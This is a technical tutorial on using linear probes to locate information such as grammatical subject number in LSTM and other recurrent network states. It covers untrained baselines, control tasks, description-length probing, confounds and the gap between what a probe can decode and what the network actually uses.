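# Reading probe weights to locate information in recurrent network states

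## Recurrent states, probes and the question of where

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time. After each element it updates its recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that is all it carries forward. Anything the network retains about a sentence's first word when it reaches the tenth must therefore be in those numbers. To find out what the state contains, researchers train a probe, a second, much smaller model that predicts some property of the input from the state. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the state. Large weights sometimes mark where the network keeps the property, but a large weight can also fall on a number that has nothing to do with it. Telling these cases apart takes more work than fitting the probe.

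### The state and its update

The plainest recurrent network has the update

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of numbers representing the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word, and $W$ and $U$ are matrices that are learned in training and stay the same at every step. The function $f$ maps each coordinate separately, usually into the range from −1 to 1. Each coordinate of $h$ is called a unit. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) describes how to turn this network into a language model by adding an output layer that converts $h_t$ into a probability for each possible next word.

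The matrix $W$ mixes all the old units into each new one. Nothing in the equation forces information to stay in the same unit from one step to the next, so a claim about where a recurrent network stores something has to include a time step as well as a unit.

Long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, make it easier for a unit to hold on to its content. They carry a cell state $c$, an internal memory, alongside the hidden state $h$, which is what the output layer and any higher layers receive. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard version. Without its optional extra connections it comes to

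$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ puts each gate value between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies unit by unit. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ enters the cell. The forget gate $f_t$ (no relation to the function $f$ above) sets how much of the old content is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into $h_t$.

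*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) includes the sentence "the boys near the car greet the guy" in its test material. To prefer "greet" over "greets", the network has to keep the information that the subject is plural while it processes "near the car". If a single unit stores this information, its input gate might open at "boys" and set the cell to 0.9, for example. Over the next three words the input gate stays at 0 and the forget gate at 1, so the cell stays at 0.9. With a forget gate of 0.9, the cell would retain 73% of its content after three words and 35% after ten.

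If the output gate stays shut until the verb is due, $h$ for this unit is 0 at "near" and "the". A probe on $h$ finds nothing in the unit at those steps, although $c$ holds the information throughout. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) treats the two together as the LSTM's recurrent state, with $h$ the fast part and $c$ the slow part. Anyone mapping an LSTM has to decide which of them to probe, because a map of $h$ alone can miss information stored in $c$.

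Cho and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has no separate cell. Its update is $h_t = z_t \circ h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \circ \tilde{h}_t$, where a single update gate $z_t$ replaces the LSTM's input and forget gates. A reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate, $\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W(r_t \circ h_{t-1}) + U x_t)$. When $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate depends almost only on the current word.

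Most work on probing recurrent states used LSTMs and GRUs, which people no longer use to build large language models, but many current open-weight models combine attention with newer kinds of recurrent layer. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) explains that a transformer stores something for every past token in a cache that grows with the text, while these recurrent layers compress the past into a state of constant size and lose some of it. Qwen3.5 has three layers of a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet for every attention layer, according to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). The state of such a layer is a matrix, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes, so it is less obvious what mapping "one coordinate" would mean. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that many tokens can contribute to the same entries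 of the state, so an entry need not stand for any particular word or fact.

### From states to a table of data

Lakretz and colleagues' sentence is a good test because a singular noun, "car", stands between the plural subject and its verb. A model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would get the verb wrong. They generated 600 sentences for each of the four singular and plural combinations of the two nouns, and ran them through an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units.

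To prepare data for a probe, one runs the trained network over every sentence, stores the state after every word, and attaches the label, here whether the subject is plural. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, collect hidden states in this way, in a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each time step in the corpus. Turned on its side and given a label column, such a matrix looks like this (the activations are illustrative):

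| Sentence | Step | Word just processed | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | … | Unit 650 | Subject plural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the | 0.02 | −0.31 | … | 0.10 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | boys | 0.71 | −0.28 | … | 0.44 | yes |
| 1 | 3 | near | 0.69 | 0.15 | … | −0.07 | yes |
| 1 | 4 | the | 0.70 | −0.22 | … | 0.12 | yes |
| 1 | 5 | car | 0.66 | −0.52 | … | −0.39 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | the | 0.02 | −0.31 | … | 0.10 | no |
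| 2 | 2 | boy | −0.64 | −0.49 | … | 0.41 | no |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |

The two rows for step 1 contain the same state, because both sentences open with "the" and the network has not yet reached a noun. Their labels differ, so no probe can separate them. Step 1 is therefore a useful check, since a score above chance there would mean that something is wrong with the data.

With 600 sentences for each of four combinations, five steps before the verb and 650 units, the table holds 7.8 million numbers for the hidden state of one layer. Storing the cell state too doubles that. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) probed the same kind of network for the same property and stored the three gates as well. They got $10n$ vectors from a sentence of $n$ words, because they stored five kinds of activation in each of two layers at every step. They labelled every vector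 with the number of the main verb, including the vectors from words before the subject.

### The linear probe

A linear probe for this table multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the subject is plural:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_{650} h_{650} + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the network stays frozen. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the name "probes" to classifiers of this sort in image networks. They stress that the measurement must never influence the model, and compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points. They also note that the fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local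 solution.

The procedure produces a held-out score, such as the share of correct predictions on sentences not used in training, and a weight vector, which has 650 numbers in this case. For a numerical property, such as the number of words so far, the probe drops the $\sigma$ and predicts the value directly, but it still has one weight per unit.

Because the probe can only take a weighted sum, its score measures how well such a sum can extract the information, not how much information is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same image file's raw code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could not use it to spot the lion quickly. In the image network ResNet-50, their probes' validation error fell from 94% at the first block they measured to 31% at the last, although no layer can add information about the image that earlier layers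 lacked.

The same thing can happen along a sentence. If the later words do not depend on the subject's number, as in the balanced set of 2,400 sentences, then after "boys" the full state can only keep or lose information about number. A linear probe's score may still rise from one step to the next, because the update has rearranged the state so that a weighted sum can recover the number. Rising scores are therefore not evidence that information arrived at those steps.

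Pooling the rows from all time steps and fitting one probe yields 650 weights that don't distinguish between steps. Fitting a separate probe to each step's rows yields 5 × 650 = 3,250 weights, a grid of units by steps, which is roughly what people mean by a map. *NeuroView-RNN* (2022) gets a similar grid by joining the hidden states from all time steps into one long vector, feeding that to a single linear classifier, and inspecting the weights to see which steps contribute most to each class. But that classifier is the model's own output layer, so its weights help produce the model's answer, unlike those of a probe, which is a separate model fitted afterwards.

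### The hope that weights would show more

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the method to the hidden states of a recurrent translation system to find out what syntax it had learned.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) gave the influential account of probing for recurrent networks in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They hypothesise that the network tracks some variable, such as the length of the sentence so far. They work out its expected value at each step, then train a "diagnostic classifier" to predict the sequence of values from the sequence of hidden states. If the classifier succeeds, they conclude that the network computes the variable. They add that one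 can learn more from where the classifier fails, or from its weights.

The maps come from that last suggestion, which went with a view about linear probes. Belinkov reports that Hupkes and colleagues thought a linear classifier would pick out features the network uses, while a more complex one might find features it never uses. This is reasonable as a rule of thumb, since the network's next step also begins with weighted sums of its units. But the network's weighted sums need not resemble the probe's, because the network's weights were trained to predict the next word and the probe's to predict a label, and nothing requires the two sets to match.

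### Four questions

"Where is number stored?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Held-out accuracy | Probe weights | Interventions on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the property decodable? | Yes, against suitable baselines | No | No |
| In which units? | Only by fitting probes to chosen units | Candidates, which need checking | Shows which units the output depends on |
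| At which steps? | Yes, with scores for each step | Candidates, from separate probes per step | Shows at which steps a change alters the output |
| Does the network use it? | No | No | Yes |

The held-out score measures decodability, but even this result is narrower than it looks. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear codes is well defined only for a given model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. They illustrate this with a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, but when researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

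The definition matters just as much for "the boys near the car". In half of the 2,400 sentences, the two nouns have the same number, so "the subject is plural" and "the latest noun is plural" are the same label from the second noun on. A probe trained only on that half could score perfectly at the second noun by detecting either property, and its weights might then locate the wrong one.

People most want probe weights to show which units carry a property. But the weights are fitted jointly, so the size of each one depends on what the other 649 units are doing. Lakretz and colleagues were aware of this, so after picking out units by their large regression weights, they set those units to zero to see whether the model's verb choices suffered. Single units may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*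 (2019) notes that only a few units in recurrent networks look meaningful, and cites work suggesting that these matter no more to performance than the rest. It analyzes the hidden state as a whole. If that is the right level of analysis, an accurate ranking of units can still explain little about how the network works.

Probe scores are more useful than weights for finding out when a recurrent state carries a property, because one can fit and test a separate probe at each step. Weights are useful for finding out whether the same units carry the property throughout, which Giulianelli and colleagues found reason to doubt for subject number.

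Neither a probe's scores nor its weights can settle whether the network uses the information the probe found. Belinkov points out that the network and the probe are trained separately, and that the probe's training never involves the network's own task. Testing whether the network uses the information requires changing the state and observing the output. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged the state after the subject towards the correct grammatical number, and the model then produced the right verb form more often.

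Current models also show a gap between what can be decoded from a state and what the model uses. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compared two ways of recovering intermediate results from models of the Mamba family, which are recurrent throughout. Readouts of the recurrent state beat readouts of the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, on four to six of the six task families, depending on the model. The comparison favours the state somewhat, since it takes the best of several state readouts for each family. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* instead intervened on hybrid models, resetting either the attention cache or the recurrent state after the model had processed a context but before the query. It concluded that the recurrent state does not work as a memory from which the model looks up particular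 items. The two results can both be right because the models and tasks differ, but a readout alone could not have established the second.

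## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

Suppose a linear probe on the LSTM's state after phrases like "the boys near the car" correctly predicts whether the subject is singular or plural in 95% of held-out sentences. The probe's weights are worth reading only if this accuracy comes from information the network learned to keep. Several other explanations could produce the same score, and each requires a different check.

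| What else could produce the score | Check to run |
|---|---|
| The state keeps traces of recent words even without training | Fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network |
| The probe memorised which words go with which label | Control task, or test words that the probe never saw in training |
| The probe pieced the label together from a great deal of labelled data | Learning curve or description length |
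| The label goes along with word position, word frequency or the current word | Baseline probe that receives only those |
| States from one sentence are in both the training and the test set | Split the data by sentence |

Splitting by sentence takes the least effort of these and is easy to forget. Successive states of a recurrent network share much of their content. If the state after "near" is in the training set and the state after the next "the" is in the test set, and both have the same label, a probe can score well just by recognising the sentence.

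### What an untrained network already remembers

In an LSTM with random weights, the state after "car" still depends on "boys", because each state feeds into the next. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, drew the weights of their untrained LSTMs from between −0.1 and 0.1 and set all biases to zero, which leaves every gate close to one half. The cell then loses about half its content with each new word, so roughly an eighth of the content added at "boys" remains after the three words "near the car". A probe can make up for this shrinkage with larger weights.

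Jaeger (2001), in *Short term memory in echo state networks*, gave this leftover memory a measure. An echo state network is a recurrent network whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only a linear readout. A linear probe on an untrained network is exactly the same arrangement under another name. Jaeger's test feeds the network a stream of independent random numbers $u_t$. For each delay $k$, one fits a readout that reconstructs the number from $k$ steps earlier, and scores it by $R^2$, the share of the variance that it reproduces. The memory capacity is the sum over all delays:

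$$MC = \sum_k R_k^2 \le N$$

where $N$ is the number of units. The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Recombine the $N$ units into $N$ uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, which changes no linear readout's best score. $R_k^2$ is now the sum, over the coordinates, of each one's squared correlation with $u_{t-k}$. Take a single coordinate and add up its squared correlations with all the past inputs. Those inputs are uncorrelated with one another, so each squared correlation is a separate share of the coordinate's variance, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. With $N$ coordinates the total can't exceed $N$.

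A network with one unit and the update $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + u_t$ spreads its memory over many past inputs. A probe's $R^2$ is 0.19 for the current input, 0.15 for the previous one and 0.07 for the input five steps back, and the values for all delays sum to exactly 1, the network's capacity. For a chain of $N$ units in which each copies its neighbour's previous value, the $R^2$ is 1 for the $N$ most recent inputs and 0 for older ones.

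The same limit applies when each input is a list of numbers. If each word vector had 100 uncorrelated components, a linear readout could recover at most six and a half words' worth of them from 650 units. Real words are neither independent nor uncorrelated, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 650 units have more than enough room for a five-word sentence. The label "subject is plural" needs just one feature of the second word, so a probe could decode subject number well at "car" even from an untrained network. Traces of earlier words usually fade with distance, so the untrained network's score also differs from step to step, and a map over time needs a baseline for each step.

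Zhang and Bowman measured how much such traces help a probe on real text. They used probes with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag from the states of bidirectional LSTMs, which process a sentence in both directions. There were 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, which are categories that describe how a word can combine with its neighbours. The baseline predicted each word's most frequent tag. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best recurrent layer.

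| Label | Share of probe training data | Word's most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When probes are trained on all the available data to predict part of speech, a probe on an untrained network comes within about three points of one on the best trained network. With 1% of the data, the probe on the untrained network does worse than guessing each word's most frequent tag, while the probe on the trained network loses only about two points. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe on the untrained network memorised configurations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test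 this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from the network's state. Probes on every trained LSTM did worse at this than probes on the untrained ones. Training had apparently removed some information about the raw words from the states and made the tags easier to extract.

The baseline has to share the architecture of the network under study. A trained left-to-right language model reached 84.9% on supertags, slightly less than an untrained LSTM with access to context on both sides of the word. Zhang and Bowman also found that, in untrained networks, probes of the first layer were about three points more accurate on part of speech than probes of the second. The first layer also did better in most of the trained networks, so someone who had probed only those might have concluded that training puts part-of-speech information in the lower layer.

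Untrained baselines also differ in how much they randomise. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks had random word vectors too. Other baselines keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above them, which isolates what the recurrent weights learned. This stricter baseline is better for the subject-number map, since trained word vectors may already separate "boys" from "boy".

### Labels that only memorisation can predict

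Probing an untrained network shows what information the state carries without learning, and a control task shows how well a probe can do by memorizing. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags, and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word regardless of context. Nothing about "boys" predicts its random tag, so the probe has to identify the word and remember its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

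They probed ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM language model whose states many systems used as word representations at the time. On its first recurrent layer, the part-of-speech results in per cent were:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions of the state | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
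| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracies on the real task are almost identical, although the large nonlinear probe can memorise nearly everything. Even a linear probe learned 71% of a meaningless labelling, so linearity alone does not prevent memorisation. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, did little to make the nonlinear ones more selective, and it lowered the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

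The nonlinear probe often tagged the "Systems" of "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the nonlinear probe picked up separate cues for plurals and proper nouns and combined them into one category itself.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between networks. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word vectors, although its accuracies of 96.6% and 96.3% suggest that training made almost no difference. The probe on the untrained network had far easier access to the word's identity and probably relied on it more.

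Applying this method to subject number would mean giving each subject noun a random label and attaching it to every state of the sentence. But such test material often uses few nouns, and with twenty nouns and 650 units, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling. The control score would then be near 100% and the selectivity near zero, even if the network represented number well. A better approach is to train the probe on some nouns and test it on others. Memorising the training nouns does not help with the new ones, so a probe that still predicts number must be using something the two sets share.

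*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the reasoning behind control tasks. It tested a probe that prompts the language model itself for the label, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked this probe the worst in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain a random labelling and that any success must therefore come from the probe alone. The objection has some force, since a control tag is a function of the word's identity, which the state does carry. A control score is best treated as a useful measure of how easily a given probe can exploit word identity in a given state.

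### Counting the bits

Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by reducing the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang made probes more selective by making them smaller. Both methods require someone to choose how much data to use or how small to make the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this choice by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states.

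If a probe gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A coin-flip guess costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.95 costs 0.07. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, however, and its cost has to enter the sum somehow. Voita and Titov's online code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block goes at the full price, with no probe. Sender and receiver then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total is

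$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the state and label of example $j$, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$.

This invented example has 800 sentences and two labels, singular and plural. Each probability is the geometric mean of the correct label's probabilities within a block.

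| Labels sent | Trained network: probability | Bits | Untrained network: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | | 192 | | 319 |

Both probes reach the same final accuracy, but encoding the labels takes two thirds more bits with the untrained network because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy. Without any probe, the labels would take 800 bits, so they are compressed by a factor of 4.2 with the trained network and 2.5 with the untrained one.

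On ELMo's word vectors, before any recurrent layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The description length, as expected, was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302). The gap was wider in the first recurrent layer, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones.

They also compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random matrices in the layers above. For part of speech, the probe's accuracy was 97.8% on the trained first layer and 95.7% on the random one, while the code length was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, accuracy fell from 86.4% on the trained layer to 77.6% on the random one, and the code length grew from 570 to 1,081 kilobits.

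Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed for the probe, accuracy on part of speech was 97.48% for ELMo's first layer and 97.31% for its second. With another, it was 97.38% for the first and 97.48% for the second. Description length ranked the layers the same way every time. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy is therefore too small a basis for choosing which layer to map without at least rerunning the probe a few times.

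All these probes had hidden layers, so they had no single weight per unit. But the online code works with any probe, including the linear probe whose weights will be read. It only requires fitting the same probe to growing portions of the data, which takes no new software.

### No more information than the words

A more basic objection comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They propose that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. Write $T$ for the label, $S$ for the sentence and $R$ for the representation. A network computes $R$ from $S$ alone, and processing cannot create information about $T$, so

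$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

They also assume that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector. This is plausible for real-valued vectors, and it means that one could in principle recover the sentence from the representations. On this measure, a trained network's representations then contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the text does, and so would those of any untrained network that also kept its vectors distinct.

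The assumption needs more care with a recurrent state, which has a fixed size and depends only on the words read so far. A state of 650 32-bit numbers holds 20,800 bits, and a word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to 15.6 bits, so the state could distinguish arbitrary texts of at most about 1,300 words. Pimentel and colleagues set finite precision aside. That is harmless for a five-word sentence, but a recurrent model partway through a long document must have lost some information.

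Their argument also reverses the usual advice about simple probes. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound. If the goal is to measure information, one should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or has merely learned the task. To Pimentel and colleagues this is a false choice, because in terms of information there is no difference.

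They still want a baseline, and build it by degrading the representation. A control function $c$ throws part of $R$ away, for example everything except which word it is, and the gain is what the full representation adds:

$$I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

They tried this with BERT, a transformer, in eleven languages. For part of speech, BERT gave higher estimates than the word-only control in only five. For dependency labels, which describe how two words relate grammatically, its estimates were higher in every language analysed, but by at most 12%. In a reply to both sides, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that scrambling the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to degrading the representations, provided the control is randomised.

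"The state encodes subject number" can mean that a particular family of probes, with a stated amount of data, extracts number more easily from this state than from some alternative, such as an untrained network's state. Given the data-processing inequality, it cannot mean that the state contains information the words lacked. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that ease of extraction needs a formal definition, and Voita and Titov's code length is one candidate. A map of probe weights needs only this weaker sense of encoding. It therefore makes sense to choose a linear probe because its weights can be read unit by unit, even though a more complex probe might give a tighter bound on the information.

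### Position, frequency and other stand-ins

The degraded representation is also useful for thinking about confounds, which are properties that correlate with the label and that a probe can detect instead. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe that detects only how common a word is will beat chance at telling determiners from nouns. Grammatical number has a milder version of the same problem, because the singular of a noun is often more common than its plural.

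Position is the more misleading confound in recurrent networks. An LSTM usually starts from a state of zeros and moves away from it with each word, so early states differ systematically from later ones even without training. In the sentences built like "the boys near the car greet the guy", the subject is always the second word and the competing noun is always the fifth. A probe trained across all time steps to tell subjects from other nouns could get every case right by distinguishing early states from late ones. Its largest weights would then fall on the units that drift most over the sentence, and these could easily be mistaken for the units that encode whether a noun is the subject.

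A probe for subject number can't rely on word position, because singular and plural subjects occupy the same position. Where one can choose the sentences, designing them to remove such cues is the best remedy. For the probe that distinguishes subjects from other nouns, one could add openings of different lengths ("yesterday the boys…", "as usual the boys…") so that the step number no longer predicts the answer.

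With natural text, one can fit a second probe that receives only the suspected confounds: the step number, the logarithm of the word's frequency and perhaps the identity of the current word. If it scores 90% and the probe on the state scores 93%, the gain over the confounds is only three points, and the state probe's weights will mostly reflect the confounds. Comparing scores within narrow bands of frequency or position also helps, because a confound that hardly varies within a band can't contribute much to the score there.

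Frequency can affect the network as well as the probe. Lee and colleagues cite a study of two transformers, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, that found a linear code for relations whose members often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Readers may learn little about rare words from an average score over a test set full of common ones.

### Why a good score locates so little

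Even when all the checks come out well, a high probe score on a chosen group of units often fails to show that the property is located there, because networks tend to carry the same information in many places. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can represent and process information redundantly across many components. In recurrent networks, $W$ mixes the units, which can produce the same redundancy.

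A probe can predict subject number accurately even when no single unit appears to store it. As a toy case, suppose each of the 650 units carries subject number as +1 or −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single unit predicts the number correctly only 63% of the time. A probe that averages $m$ units is correct with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{m}/3)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so with 65 units it is correct 99.6% of the time.

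The state can be divided into ten non-overlapping groups of 65 units, and a probe reading any one group is 99.6% accurate. Whichever group a researcher tested first would look like the place where the network stores number. Removing that group from the probe's input would barely change its accuracy, because the other 585 units are enough for a nearly perfect score.

Accuracy can support a claim about location only if the chosen units beat random groups of the same size and the remaining units do clearly worse than the full state. Neither condition holds in the toy case, which is the correct result. If one unit held number and the rest held nothing, every group that included that unit would score well and all others would score at chance.

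Low accuracy also doesn't show that a location lacks the information. Barez and colleagues list inferring a property's absence from a low score as a misuse of probing. In the toy case, the unit with 63% accuracy carries exactly as much information about number as any other unit.

### Decodable but unused, used but barely decodable

Even a probe score that survives every comparison does not show whether the network relies on the information the probe found. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found cases where easily decoded information had little influence on the output, and cases where the reverse was true. They studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and carries one vector, called a token, for each. An additional CLS token gathers information from the whole image and supplies the answer. They trained a 12-layer model to count between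 one and ten black shapes on an empty grid, until it made no errors.

Linear probes were trained to predict the count from single tokens at each layer. Separately, Huang and Chang used activation patching to test whether a token's activation influenced the model's answer. They copied the activation from a run on one image into the same layer of a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In a typical pair, one image had two shapes and the other had only one of them.

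| Token | Middle layers: probe | Middle layers: patching | Final layers: probe | Final layers: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch containing a shape | Weak | Changes the answer | Above 90% | No effect |
| CLS | Above 90% | No effect | High | Changes the answer |

The middle-layer result for patches with shapes is the most surprising. The copied token came from a shape present in both images, so copying it added no shape. Yet the answer changed from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 1, to match the image the token came from. The token carried some information about the total, although the probe could barely extract it. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and report that the pattern is general.

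Further tests suggest that the information really was imprecise. Copying a token from an image with three shapes into a run with only one shape raised the answer to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), but never to 3. In a run with two shapes, replacing both shapes' tokens with their counterparts from the three-shape image did raise the answer to 3, at layers 6 to 9.

The weak probe scores may partly reflect the small dataset. The probes were trained on 750 of the 1,000 images, and each token has 768 numbers. A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can fit those examples perfectly and still generalise badly. However, the same kind of probe passed 90% on the final layers with the same amount of data, so the count was at least much harder to extract from the middle layers. Patching also replaces the whole token, so the experiment shows that the token matters but not which part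 of its content does.

Huang and Chang offer a tentative explanation of the CLS result. In the middle layers, the CLS token already has a good estimate of the count, but later layers keep writing into it from the patches, so a value patched into it doesn't last. By the final layers this writing has stopped, so the count still held in the patches no longer reaches the CLS token.

This example comes from one small transformer, but a probe's accuracy can also differ from the network's use of the information in a recurrent state. An LSTM cell may still hold the subject's number several words after the verb, where the network no longer needs it, because the forget gate hasn't cleared it. A probe there would be accurate, but changing the cell might not affect the output. Moving a state along an accurate probe's direction can also leave the output unchanged. Conversely, the network may depend heavily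 on the state at a step where the probe does poorly, so a low score is no reason to exclude that step from interventions such as ablation or amnesic probing, which deletes the decoded property from the state.

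## Fitting a probe whose weights can be compared

Two researchers could probe the same LSTM for subject number, both reach 95% accuracy on held-out sentences, and still identify different units as important. They may have used different vectors, scaled the units differently or penalised large weights to different degrees. These choices often barely affect accuracy, but they can change a single weight by several orders of magnitude.

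### Hidden state, cell state or gate

Suppose that one unit of an LSTM stores the subject's number in its cell state $c$, as +2 for plural and −2 for singular, and that its output gate is at 0.01 because the verb is still several words away. The unit's hidden value is then

$$h = 0.01 \times \tanh(\pm 2) \approx \pm 0.0096$$

A linear probe that should output +1 for plural and −1 for singular needs a weight of 0.5 if it reads the cell value and about 104 if it reads the hidden value. Both probes are right as long as the gate stays at 0.01. But the rest of the network barely receives the signal in $h$. Through a connection with a weight of 1, switching the subject from singular to plural changes another unit's input by 0.02, compared with 1.9 if the gate were fully open.

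When the gate opens just before the verb, the weight the probe needs on $h$ falls from 104 to about 1. A map of raw weights on $h$ would therefore make the unit look less important just when the network starts to use it.

The cell state $c$ is better for locating where an LSTM stores a property for later, while the hidden state $h$ is better for finding what the output layer and the other units receive at a given step. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) measured how often LSTM gates were nearly shut (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9) on test text. It found no cell that the output gate consistently revealed to the hidden state or consistently blocked. A unit's scale in $h$ can therefore change from step to step, so no fixed correction will turn a map of $h$ into a map of $c$.

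Probes trained on gates can also score well. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe on each kind of activation. The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent, averaged over time steps, for sentences where the language model preferred the correct verb.

| Layer | $h$ | $c$ | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74 | 76 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Second | 90 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 87 |

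The network recomputes every gate at each step, so it can't store number in the gates between steps. If a probe scores well on a gate, that shows number reaches the part of the network that controls the memory. Average gate values don't show where the network stores number either. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) points out that the average forget gate alone does not determine whether an LSTM preserves its state, because the other gates and the candidate also matter.

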